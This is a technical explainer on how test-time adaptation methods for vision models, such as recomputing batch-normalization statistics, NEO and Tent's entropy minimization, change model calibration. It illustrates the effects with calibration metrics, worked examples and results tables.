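# How test-time adaptation affects the calibration of perception models

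## Calibration, and models that update themselves while in use

Test-time adaptation methods update a deployed machine learning model on the unlabeled inputs it receives. Researchers developed them largely for vision. A network trained on clear daylight photographs loses accuracy in fog or behind a dirty lens, and adaptation can recover part of the loss. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a classifier attaches to its predictions match the share of those predictions that are correct. An update that makes a network more accurate can improve or worsen its calibration. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described the reliability of adapted models as largely unexplored.

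The probabilities matter because people base procedures on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic system that refers its low-confidence cases to a doctor. If the system is overconfident, it won't refer some cases that a doctor should see.

### Measuring calibration

An image classifier computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. That highest probability is the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

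P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p.

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The model is overconfident at that level if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. This condition applies only to the top class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives both this condition and a stricter one, which requires the same agreement for the whole list of class probabilities, but most work on adaptation uses the weaker one.

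No finite test set can check the condition at every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of images.

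The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. Take 100 predictions. The model makes 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

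A cruder measure is the overall confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all predictions. Mean confidence here is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.69, so the gap is 0.09, the same as the ECE, because no bin is underconfident. If the model had instead got 33 of the 40 less confident predictions right, accuracy would be 0.78 and the overall gap would be zero, but the ECE would double to 0.18. Overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in the other cancel in the overall gap but not in the ECE. The ECE is never smaller than the size of the overall gap, and the two are equal only when no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

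The choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, used 10 bins for one benchmark and 30 for another. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little, though differences within one paper are safer to interpret.

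### Why ECE needs company

A model can be calibrated but useless. If a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image, its confidence is always 0.1. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, its accuracy is also 0.1, so its ECE is close to zero. Nado and colleagues mention this case in a footnote as a known weakness of the measure.

Two other measures, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL), detect it. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, with the label written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. NLL is the average of −log(probability given to the true class), and it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Unlike ECE, both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

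A second model might put 0.9 on its predicted class, spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine classes, and be right 80% of the time. It is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10, so it ranks below the uniform model on ECE even though it is more useful. It ranks higher on both proper scores, for which lower values are better. Its Brier score is 0.37, compared with 0.90 for the uniform model, and its NLL is 0.98, compared with 2.30.

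Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the decomposition that explains the difference:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty depends only on how varied the labels are. Reliability measures calibration error and is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution measures how far predictions for individual images depart from the overall class frequencies, and is zero for the uniform model. A better Brier score after adaptation can thus come from better calibration, better separation of the classes, or both. Ovadia and colleagues note that NLL can give too much weight to very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Neither score shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which still requires comparing mean confidence with accuracy.

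### Distribution shift and the corruption benchmarks

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) distinguishes several kinds, two of which recur in this field. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks in an image, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Under label shift, the classes look the same but their frequencies change, as when a camera moves from a city street to a motorway, where pedestrians are rare. Most adaptation methods address covariate shift.

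The standard tests come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for small images in ten and a hundred classes. Adaptation studies usually report results at severity 5, the worst. Some papers add the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied, for a total of 19.

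Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, because the benchmark was meant to measure how well a network handles damage it has never seen. Test-time adaptation doesn't fit that request well, because an adapting network learns from the damaged images on which researchers then score it, though it never sees the labels. Its accuracy therefore measures how much a model can recover once the new conditions have arrived, which is different from what a fixed network's accuracy measures.

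The benchmarks are also a weaker test for models trained on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a web-scale set of images for training vision models, and easily found noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts like those in ImageNet-C. Most of these corruptions are therefore no longer a shift for a network trained on such data. This affects results for CLIP, a model trained on web images that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. It affects results for networks trained on ImageNet alone much less.

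### What shift does to a network that does not adapt

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were overconfident even on ordinary test images. They attributed this to training with negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower this loss further only by becoming more confident, and it continues to do so. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the test images got worse.

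Distribution shift widens the gap between confidence and accuracy because accuracy falls more than confidence does. Ovadia and colleagues measured a standard network on every corrupted version of CIFAR-10 and found a median ECE of 0.127, with an ECE of 0.288 or more on the worst quarter of the versions. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number chosen on labeled validation images. This changes confidence without changing any predicted class. It cut the median ECE to 0.049, but a quarter of the versions still had an ECE of at least 0.180. A temperature chosen for clean images does not work well on badly corrupted ones, and choosing a new one in the ordinary way requires labels that a deployed model does not have.

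Hekler and colleagues compared older networks, such as ResNet and the original Vision Transformer, with newer ones that had extensive pretraining. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older networks but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones, because the shift partly offset their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling sometimes worsened calibration under shift. It raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.034 at severity 5, because it had removed the underconfidence that would have offset the shift's effect.

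The newer designs do not keep this advantage on every kind of data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, and ECE rose with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. Specialised applications often lack such data, so it is safer to expect the older pattern there, in which overconfidence grows with the shift.

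### The adaptation setting

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define test-time adaptation as adapting a trained model, called the source model, to unlabeled test inputs. The training data are usually unavailable, either for privacy reasons or because they are not distributed with the model. Among older approaches to distribution shift, domain adaptation uses images from the new conditions during training, and domain generalization trains a model to be robust in advance and does not update it afterward.

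Within test-time adaptation the main division concerns memory:

- In online adaptation, images arrive as a stream of batches. The model sees each batch once, updates itself, predicts, and carries the updated parameters to the next batch.
- In single-image adaptation, the model adapts to one image, predicts, and returns to its original state. A variant does the same with a small batch.

Liang and colleagues also include methods that pass over the whole test set many times before making predictions, which suits an archive better than a camera on a moving car. In the online setting, errors can accumulate because a bad update on one batch affects every later batch. Single-image adaptation avoids this problem but has only one unlabeled example to learn from.

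Methods also differ in what they change. Some only recompute the means and variances that certain layers use to standardize their inputs. Others take gradient steps on a loss that needs no labels, most commonly the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Xiao and Snoek also include methods that leave the network unchanged and instead alter the input image, or the text prompt in a model such as CLIP.

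Calibration is harder both to achieve and to measure on a stream. Nam and colleagues ran a fixed network through 15 corruption types in succession. Its ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last thousand images, but the two reliability diagrams looked markedly different, so no single correction would have worked for both. When the model also changes from batch to batch, an ECE computed over the whole stream pools the predictions of many slightly different models. If the early ones are underconfident in some bin and the late ones overconfident, the errors cancel, and the pooled ECE is lower than the average of the ECEs for each stretch. A low ECE over a long stream is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, unless it is accompanied by a plot of ECE over time.

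### How the confidence gap moves

Because the overall gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, its movement between any two states of a model follows at once:

change in gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy.

If adaptation raises accuracy by ten points and confidence by four, the gap (confidence minus accuracy) falls by six points. This helps an overconfident model and hurts an underconfident one. If confidence rises by ten points and accuracy by four, the gap rises by six points and the effects are reversed. To tell whether a method that "makes the model more confident" improves calibration, we also need to know how accuracy changed and whether the model was initially overconfident or underconfident.

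*MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports all the quantities needed to check this on real networks. The table gives its results for Tent, a widely used online method that lowers the entropy of predictions on each batch. The gap column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Network and benchmark | Adaptation | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
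| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C | none | 0.536 | 0.746 | +0.211 | 0.211 | 2.49 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 0.678 | 0.746 | +0.068 | 0.069 | 1.25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | none | 0.179 | 0.332 | +0.153 | 0.154 | 5.22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Tent | 0.366 | 0.409 | +0.043 | 0.048 | 3.25 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-C | none | 0.184 | 0.374 | +0.190 | 0.190 | 5.49 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-C | Tent | 0.342 | 0.405 | +0.063 | 0.064 | 3.46 |
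| ResNet-34, ImageNet-C | Tent, loss doubled | 0.366 | 0.439 | +0.073 | 0.073 | 3.29 |

On CIFAR-100-C, confidence hardly changed, and calibration improved because accuracy rose closer to it. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50's confidence rose by nearly 8 points and its accuracy by nearly 19, so its ECE fell by more than two thirds. These networks are still overconfident after adapting, but much less so than before, despite entropy minimization's reputation for causing overconfidence.

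In the two Tent rows for ResNet-34, by contrast, doubling the loss raised accuracy by a further 2.4 points and confidence by 3.4, and ECE worsened from 0.064 to 0.073. NLL still improved because the stronger update put more probability on the true class on average, even though it made the model slightly more overconfident. The doubled loss is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but anyone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which cases to pass to a person would have to reset it.

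The same paper includes a real counterpart to the uniform model. Kim and colleagues adapted the ResNet-34 with a loss that only reduced disagreement among randomly perturbed copies of its last layer. This loss gave the lowest ECE of all those they compared, 0.037, but accuracy was only 0.298 and NLL was 3.82, both worse than with plain Tent.

The effect of adaptation on calibration depends as much on the network's initial calibration as on the method. In a separate comparison in the paper, an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C had an accuracy of 0.208, a mean confidence of 0.225 and an ECE of 0.058, so adaptation had little overconfidence to remove. In fog, ResNet-34 stayed overconfident throughout the stream during adaptation with Tent. The smaller EfficientNet-B0 stayed underconfident, so an update that raised its confidence faster than its accuracy would have improved its calibration.

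## Recomputing batch statistics on corrupted images

The simplest kind of test-time adaptation replaces certain averages stored in a network with averages over the incoming images, without taking any gradient steps. In 2020, Nado and colleagues at Google measured how this affects calibration. They knew of no earlier attempt to use normalization to correct miscalibration under covariate shift.

### Batch normalization

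Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. Batch normalization standardizes every channel separately:

output = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here x is an activation, and μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over every position in every image of a batch. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the affine parameters, the scale γ and the shift β, in training.

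During training, the layer computes μ and σ² for each batch and keeps running averages of them. In ordinary use the network applies those stored averages, so its prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. The adapted network uses the mean and variance of the incoming batch instead. The learned weights, including γ and β, do not change. The adaptation requires no labels and adds little computation. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 took 41.1 milliseconds per batch of 64 images with the recomputation and 38.7 without it.

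Yanghao Li and colleagues proposed the idea before the Google study, in their 2016 method AdaBN, which recomputes the statistics over all the new data or keeps a running average of them. In 2020, at about the same time as the Google team, Steffen Schneider and colleagues showed that statistics from the new images make networks more robust to covariate shift. Later researchers call much the same procedure BN Adapt or, in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025), Norm Adaptation.

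To see what the recomputation can repair, suppose a network sorts patches of road into bare asphalt and painted markings, and one of its channels responds to brightness. The training images contain equal amounts of asphalt, which gives an activation of 2, and paint, which gives 6, so the stored mean is 4 and the stored standard deviation is 2. If we ignore ε, γ and β, normalization maps asphalt to (2 − 4)/2 = −1 and paint to (6 − 4)/2 = +1.

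Fog brightens the whole scene and flattens its contrast, so asphalt now gives 6 and paint 8. The stored statistics normalize these to +1 and +2. Foggy asphalt therefore has the value that paint had in training, and the later layers are likely to misclassify it. Normalizing with the foggy batch's own mean of 7 and standard deviation of 1 returns asphalt to −1 and paint to +1. This correction is exact because the fog changed every activation by the same linear rule. Real fog is thicker over distant objects, so a single mean and variance per channel can undo only part of its effect.

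### The 2020 experiments

Nado and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested both on all 19 corruptions at five severities, using batches of 500 images for CIFAR-10-C and 100 for ImageNet-C. They compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble of ten separately trained networks whose probabilities they averaged. They tested each with stored batch statistics and again with recomputed ones.

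For single networks, recomputing batch statistics raised accuracy on the corrupted images and lowered both the Brier score and the ECE. It did better than temperature scaling with stored statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, the Brier score of the ensemble with recomputed statistics hardly changed as the corruption became more severe. The method also slowed the decline on a set of advertising-click records, so it is not specific to images.

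About 100 images were enough to estimate the statistics, and larger batches helped only marginally. Computing the statistics on the first batch of each corrupted test set and reusing them for later batches was only slightly worse than recomputing them every time, which means that most of the benefit comes from matching the conditions rather than the particular images. A camera could collect one batch when the weather changes, then use its statistics to classify later images one at a time. Its predictions would no longer depend on the other images in a batch, a dependence that an attacker could exploit. When the researchers mixed up to 19 corruptions in one batch, the gain shrank, but recomputed statistics still did better than stored ones.

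### Why confidence comes closer to accuracy

Nado and colleagues attribute the original miscalibration to activations that fall outside their training range. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and their outputs can be wrong at any level of confidence. To check this, the team measured how far the activations just before the final layer had moved from their training distribution. Larger shifts went with worse Brier scores, and recomputing the batch statistics moved the activations back toward the training distribution.

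That correlation alone is weak evidence, since severe corruption could cause both things separately. The team also intervened on the layers directly. Recomputing the statistics in only the last normalization layer made the network noticeably worse than keeping all the stored statistics, so the mismatch in earlier layers matters too. However, a network they built with a single normalization layer, just before the final linear layer, kept most of the calibration gain.

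On ImageNet-C, confidence was slightly lower with recomputed statistics, and accuracy at each level of confidence was higher. This result was not guaranteed, because returning activations to the trained range could have moved a damaged image into a region where the network is confident and wrong. The researchers suggest that the match with training is only partial, because recomputation aligns each channel's mean and variance but not the correlations between channels, which they found still differed from training.

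They also compare the variance to a temperature, which lowers confidence more when it is larger. Batch normalization divides activations by √(σ² + ε), so it divides them by a larger number when they vary more within the batch. Unlike an ordinary temperature, the variance requires no labels and changes with every batch.

Recomputing batch statistics is only loosely comparable to temperature scaling, because each channel has its own variance, and new means and variances can change the predicted class, which a temperature never does. Recomputation can also raise confidence. In the fog example, the batch's standard deviation is half the stored one, so normalizing with it doubles the distance between asphalt and paint.

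An experiment with ε, a fixed part of the divisor, provides better support. Nado and colleagues increased ε on clean test images and could multiply it by about a hundred before accuracy collapsed. Within that limit, larger values noticeably lowered the ECE of single networks but did not help ensembles.

### When accuracy and calibration move apart

The results were mixed on photographs without artificial corruption. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. In the table, the figure before each arrow uses stored statistics and the figure after it uses recomputed ones.

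| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-V2 | 62.02% → 58.32% | 0.085 → 0.065 | 6% worse |
| Ensemble of ResNet-50s, ImageNet-V2 | 65.50% → 62.08% | 0.020 → 0.026 | 8% worse |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet-A | 1.80% → 1.87% | 0.407 → 0.290 | 8% better |

ImageNet-V2 closely resembles the training data, so the stored statistics still fit it, and replacing them with estimates from one batch lowers accuracy. The single network's ECE fell anyway, so its confidence must have dropped by more than its accuracy. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence fell from about 70.5% to 64.8%. Its worse Brier score indicates that it also became less able to tell the classes apart, and that this outweighed the gain in calibration. The stored statistics are therefore the better choice for anyone who wants the best predictions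 on such images.

The ensemble was already nearly calibrated, and averaging the probabilities of ten networks tends to lower confidence. Lowering it further could remove little overconfidence and may have caused underconfidence. Recomputation also worsened the ensemble's ECE on ImageNet-C, while improving its accuracy and Brier score. Nado and colleagues attribute that result to the number of bins. Underconfidence would also explain it, and ECE alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

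The large drop in ECE on ImageNet-A has little practical value because the network still misclassified about 98% of the images. When accuracy is below 2%, nearly all of the ECE is overconfidence, so mean confidence must have fallen from roughly 42% to 31%.

Recomputation also failed on ImageNet-C for a network trained on 300 million additional images with a technique called Noisy Student. Both accuracy and calibration were worse than with stored statistics. The researchers think so large a collection probably contains many images like the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics already covered them. Statistics computed from a hundred test images are a poor replacement for the stored ones.

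### Calibration figures since 2025

More recent measurements on corrupted images agree with the 2020 results. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (Han, Yang and Kim, 2025) includes statistics-only adaptation in its comparison. TinyImageNet-C is a corrupted set of small images in 200 classes. The last column gives the adapted network's error as a percentage of the unadapted network's, averaged over the corruptions.

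| Benchmark | Severity | ECE, stored | ECE, recomputed | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5 | 0.102 | 0.049 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | mean of 1–5 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 101.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5 | 0.177 | 0.083 | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | mean of 1–5 | 0.117 | 0.069 | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 5 | 0.162 | 0.137 | 94.4% |
| TinyImageNet-C | mean of 1–5 | 0.135 | 0.121 | 98.2% |

ECE fell in every row, by about half on the two CIFAR benchmarks at severity 5 but by only a sixth on TinyImageNet-C. Tent, the subject of the next section, also recomputes the statistics before it takes any gradient step, so part of its effect on calibration may come from the recomputation alone.

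On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, ECE fell although the relative error rose slightly above 100%. Averaging ratios gives great weight to mild corruptions, where an increase in error from 5% to 7% counts as a rise of 40%. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured accuracy separately for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Recomputation raised mean accuracy at severity 5 from 56.5% to 79.6%, but it lowered accuracy in seven combinations, almost all of them mild, such as light fog and small changes of brightness. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate on those seven, so its stored statistics needed little correction.

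Recomputing batch statistics can reduce accuracy even when corruption is severe. Sreeram and colleagues found that, at severity 5, it raised a ResNet-50's mean accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.2% to 31.7% but lowered its accuracy on defocus blur from 17.9% to 15.1%.

Results were less favorable for a network that estimates a satellite's orientation. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained the network on computer-rendered images and tested it on real photographs of a mock-up, taken under diffuse light or a harsh lamp. Dolgov placed a cone of possible orientations around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true orientation for 90% of rendered images. The cones contained it for only 21–38% of photographs under diffuse light and 9–15% under the lamp. Dolgov then recomputed the batch statistics in the network's last stage on half of the photographs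 and tested on the rest. The average error fell in all twelve comparisons, but the cones still contained the true orientation for only 24–40% of photographs under diffuse light and 11–20% under the lamp.

These figures measure coverage, not ECE, and do not contradict those of Han and colleagues. A classifier's confidence is an output of the adapted layers, so new statistics change it along with the prediction. Dolgov set the width of the cone, about 0.5 radians, from errors on rendered images, and adaptation did not change it. The average error on the photographs was still 0.9 to 1.4 radians after adaptation. Adapting the network does not update margins of error derived from old test results, and deriving new ones requires labeled images from the new conditions.

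### Small batches and batches of one class

All these results, except the satellite's, assume that the batch contains a fair mixture of classes. On the road on a clear day, a batch might instead contain only patches of paint, half of them worn, with an activation of 5, and half fresh, with an activation of 7. Normalizing with the stored mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2 gives +0.5 and +1.5, both closer to paint's training value than to asphalt's. But the batch has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalizing with its own statistics gives worn paint a value of −1, the same value that asphalt had in training.

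The batch mean depends on imaging conditions and on which classes are present, and subtracting it removes both influences. The method therefore treats label shift as covariate shift. This is a problem for video, where consecutive frames show much the same scene.

Han and colleagues tested adaptation on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, varying how far a few classes dominated each batch. Statistics-only adaptation was 61.4% accurate on the most balanced batches, 59.0% with moderate imbalance and 45.6% with the most extreme imbalance. The best method they compared reached 48.3% with the most extreme imbalance. They did not report ECE for this experiment, but mean confidence would also have had to fall by about 16 points to keep the gap between confidence and accuracy the same, and nothing in statistics-only adaptation ensures that.

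Small batches also make the statistics noisy. The mean of n independent activations has a standard error of σ/√n, which is half a standard deviation for four activations and a tenth for a hundred, so it makes sense that Nado and colleagues gained little from batches larger than 100. Each image supplies activations at many positions per channel, but neighboring activations are similar, and the last stage of a ResNet-50 has only a 7 × 7 grid of positions.

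A well-mixed batch can be small. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested three batch sizes on six corruptions. Accuracy was 82.3% with 32 images, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512, compared with 68.5% for the unadapted network. A batch of 32 kept about nine tenths of the gain from a batch of 512, so on this benchmark an unbalanced batch is a greater risk than a moderately small one. With a single image, the statistics are noisy and describe only one scene. Averaging them with the stored statistics limits the damage but leaves part of the original shift uncorrected.

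### Networks without batch normalization

Vision Transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes its mean and variance from each image's own features. It stores no averages from training, so there are none to replace.

*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) applies a related correction at the end of the network. A Vision Transformer represents each image by a list of numbers, called an embedding, just before its final linear layer. NEO keeps a running mean of the embeddings of all test images so far and subtracts it from each new embedding before classification. The theoretical justification is that, in an idealized network trained to the end on balanced classes, the embeddings of clean images average to zero, so any nonzero average must come from the shift.

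Real networks approximate this well enough for the method to work. On images with severe Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between an image's clean and noisy embeddings was −0.44 before centering and 0.49 after. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.6% to 59.2% after one batch of 64 images.

Centering affects calibration by changing the length of the embedding. In the idealized network, an embedding's direction determines the predicted class, and its length affects only the confidence. Centering brought the lengths closer to those of clean-image embeddings, and Murphy and colleagues report that it gave better calibration than the other adaptation methods they tested.

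NEO averages over all the images so far, so batch size does not matter. It is also less sensitive to the mixture of classes. Estimating the shift from images of a single class improved accuracy on the other 999 classes of ImageNet-C. That test did not measure accuracy on the class that supplied the images, where the paint example suggests harm would occur.

On a network with batch normalization, correcting only at the end of the network recovers less accuracy than recomputing batch statistics throughout it. Sreeram and colleagues tested both approaches on the ResNet-50. NEO, which corrects at the end, reached a mean accuracy of 22.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 31.7% for recomputed statistics. Defocus blur was an exception, where NEO raised accuracy to 21.1% and recomputed statistics lowered it.

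## Minimizing entropy on each incoming batch

Recomputing batch statistics leaves a network's learned weights unchanged. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, kept that recomputation and added a small amount of learning. After each batch, their method changes a few of the weights to lower the entropy of the network's predictions,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability of class k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share.

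The team arrived at this loss after seeing on CIFAR-100-C that low-entropy predictions were wrong less often than high-entropy ones, and that stronger corruption raised the entropy. They concluded that a network's certainty could stand in for the labels that a deployed model lacks.

### The algorithm

1. Before the stream begins, Tent discards the stored means and variances. It selects the affine parameters γ and β of every normalization layer for updating and freezes all other weights. The affine parameters make up less than 1% of the network.
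2. When a batch arrives, each layer normalizes it with the batch's own mean and variance, and the network outputs its predictions.
3. Tent averages the entropy of those predictions over the batch and computes the gradient of this average with respect to every γ and β.
4. It takes one step against the gradient and keeps the new values for the next batch.

The predictions in step 2 come before the update in step 4, so each update affects only later batches. The first batch benefits only from the recomputed statistics. Running the network a second time on the same batch lets the update affect that batch too, but adds computation. Kim and colleagues found that Tent took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long to run as the unadapted network and used 1.7 to 2.2 times as much memory.

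It is important to update only γ and β. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, the network never outperformed its unadapted version. Updating only the last layer improved accuracy at first, but further steps reduced it.

### Accuracy results in 2020

Tent set a new record on ImageNet-C without changing how the network was trained. Averaged over all five severities, a ResNet-50 had an error of 44.0% with Tent and 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone. The best earlier result from a single robust training method was 50.2%, and that method required training the network on specially generated noise.

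Most of Tent's improvement over an unadapted network comes from recomputing the batch normalization statistics. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, this step cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and entropy minimization cut it further to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error fell from 67.2% to 42.6% and then to 37.3%.

Later methods have improved on these figures. In experiments by Kim and colleagues on ImageNet-C at severity 5, a ResNet-50 reached 36.6% accuracy with Tent and 44.9% with ROID, a 2024 method. Tent is still a standard baseline.

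Tent failed on some shifts from the start. It brought no improvement on ImageNet-V2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a similar re-collection of CIFAR-10 images. On a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and tested on SVHN (street photographs of house numbers), it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 8.2% in ten passes over the data.

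A high starting error does not fully explain the failure, since Kim and colleagues' ResNet-50 improved a great deal on ImageNet-C from a starting error of 82%. The predictions on SVHN contained much less correct information for Tent to use. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so 18% accuracy is about 180 times better than guessing, while 29% accuracy on ten digits is only about three times better.

In *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) later found that Tent failed on a shift that looks easier, lowering accuracy from 75.0% to 67.0% for a network trained on paintings and tested on photographs. Across all seven shifts they tested among photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, Tent raised mean accuracy from 55.6% to 57.7%.

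*Tent* measures error in its experiments and mentions calibration only in the closing discussion, where Wang and colleagues write that the entropy loss "may interact with calibration".

### The gradient of entropy

How the loss affects confidence follows from its gradient with respect to the raw scores. Write z_k for the score of class k. The derivative of the softmax function is

∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j (1[j = k] − p_k),

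where 1[j = k] is one if j and k are the same class and zero otherwise. The chain rule then gives

∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_j (log p_j + 1) · ∂p_j/∂z_k
= −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_j p_j (log p_j + 1).

The probabilities add up to one and Σ p_j log p_j equals −H, so the last sum is 1 − H. What remains is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H).

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) contains the same derivation and notes that the gradient acts on every class at once, so it sharpens the whole distribution.

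Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a class's score rises if log p_k is greater than −H, or equivalently if p_k is greater than e^(−H), and falls if p_k is smaller. For example, an image with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C has an entropy of 0.832. The threshold is therefore a probability of 0.435, and only A is above it. The table shows one step of size 1, applied directly to the scores.

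| Class | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | −0.283 | 2.283 | 0.752 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | +0.141 | 0.859 | 0.181 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | +0.142 | −0.142 | 0.067 |

The prediction is still A, but its confidence has risen from 0.665 to 0.752. If a clinic sends every case with confidence below 0.7 to a doctor, this case would have gone to a doctor before the step but not after it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the image. A second step of the same size raises the confidence to 0.83.

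*CAMA* (2026) proves that this holds in general. A step that lowers the entropy of the scores raises the top class's score by more than that of any less probable class, so its lead over each of them grows. Temperature scaling with a temperature below one also widens these leads, but it stretches all the gaps between scores by the same factor. The step in the table instead widened A's lead over B from 1 to 1.42 and left B's lead over C at 1.00.

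The size of the step depends on the confidence. With two classes, the gradient for the top class has the size

p (1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the confidence. This is zero at 0.5, peaks at about 0.22 when p is near 0.82, and falls to 0.05 at 0.99. Images of middling confidence thus supply most of the update, and they are also the images for which a review threshold matters. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) treats the weak contribution of very certain images as a flaw, which it calls reward collapse. It also describes an easy-class bias, in which the loss favors classes that already dominate the predictions.

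### A loss without labels

Ordinary training minimizes the NLL, whose gradient with respect to the score of class k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If B is the true class in the example, a training step raises B's score and lowers A's. The entropy gradient contains only p_k and H, which come from the network's output, so it is the same whichever class is true.

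Whether the step in the example helps therefore depends on how often predictions of this kind are correct, which the loss does not measure. Suppose many images have these scores.

- If 66.5% of the predictions are correct, the network was calibrated on these images, and the step makes it overconfident by nearly 9 points.
- If 80% are correct, it was underconfident by 13.5 points, and the step cuts this to about 5.

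The break-even accuracy is about 71%, halfway between the old confidence and the new. The threshold for NLL is almost the same, because the step lowers NLL by 0.12 for a correct prediction and raises it by 0.30 for a wrong one. Average NLL therefore improves only if more than 71% of predictions are correct.

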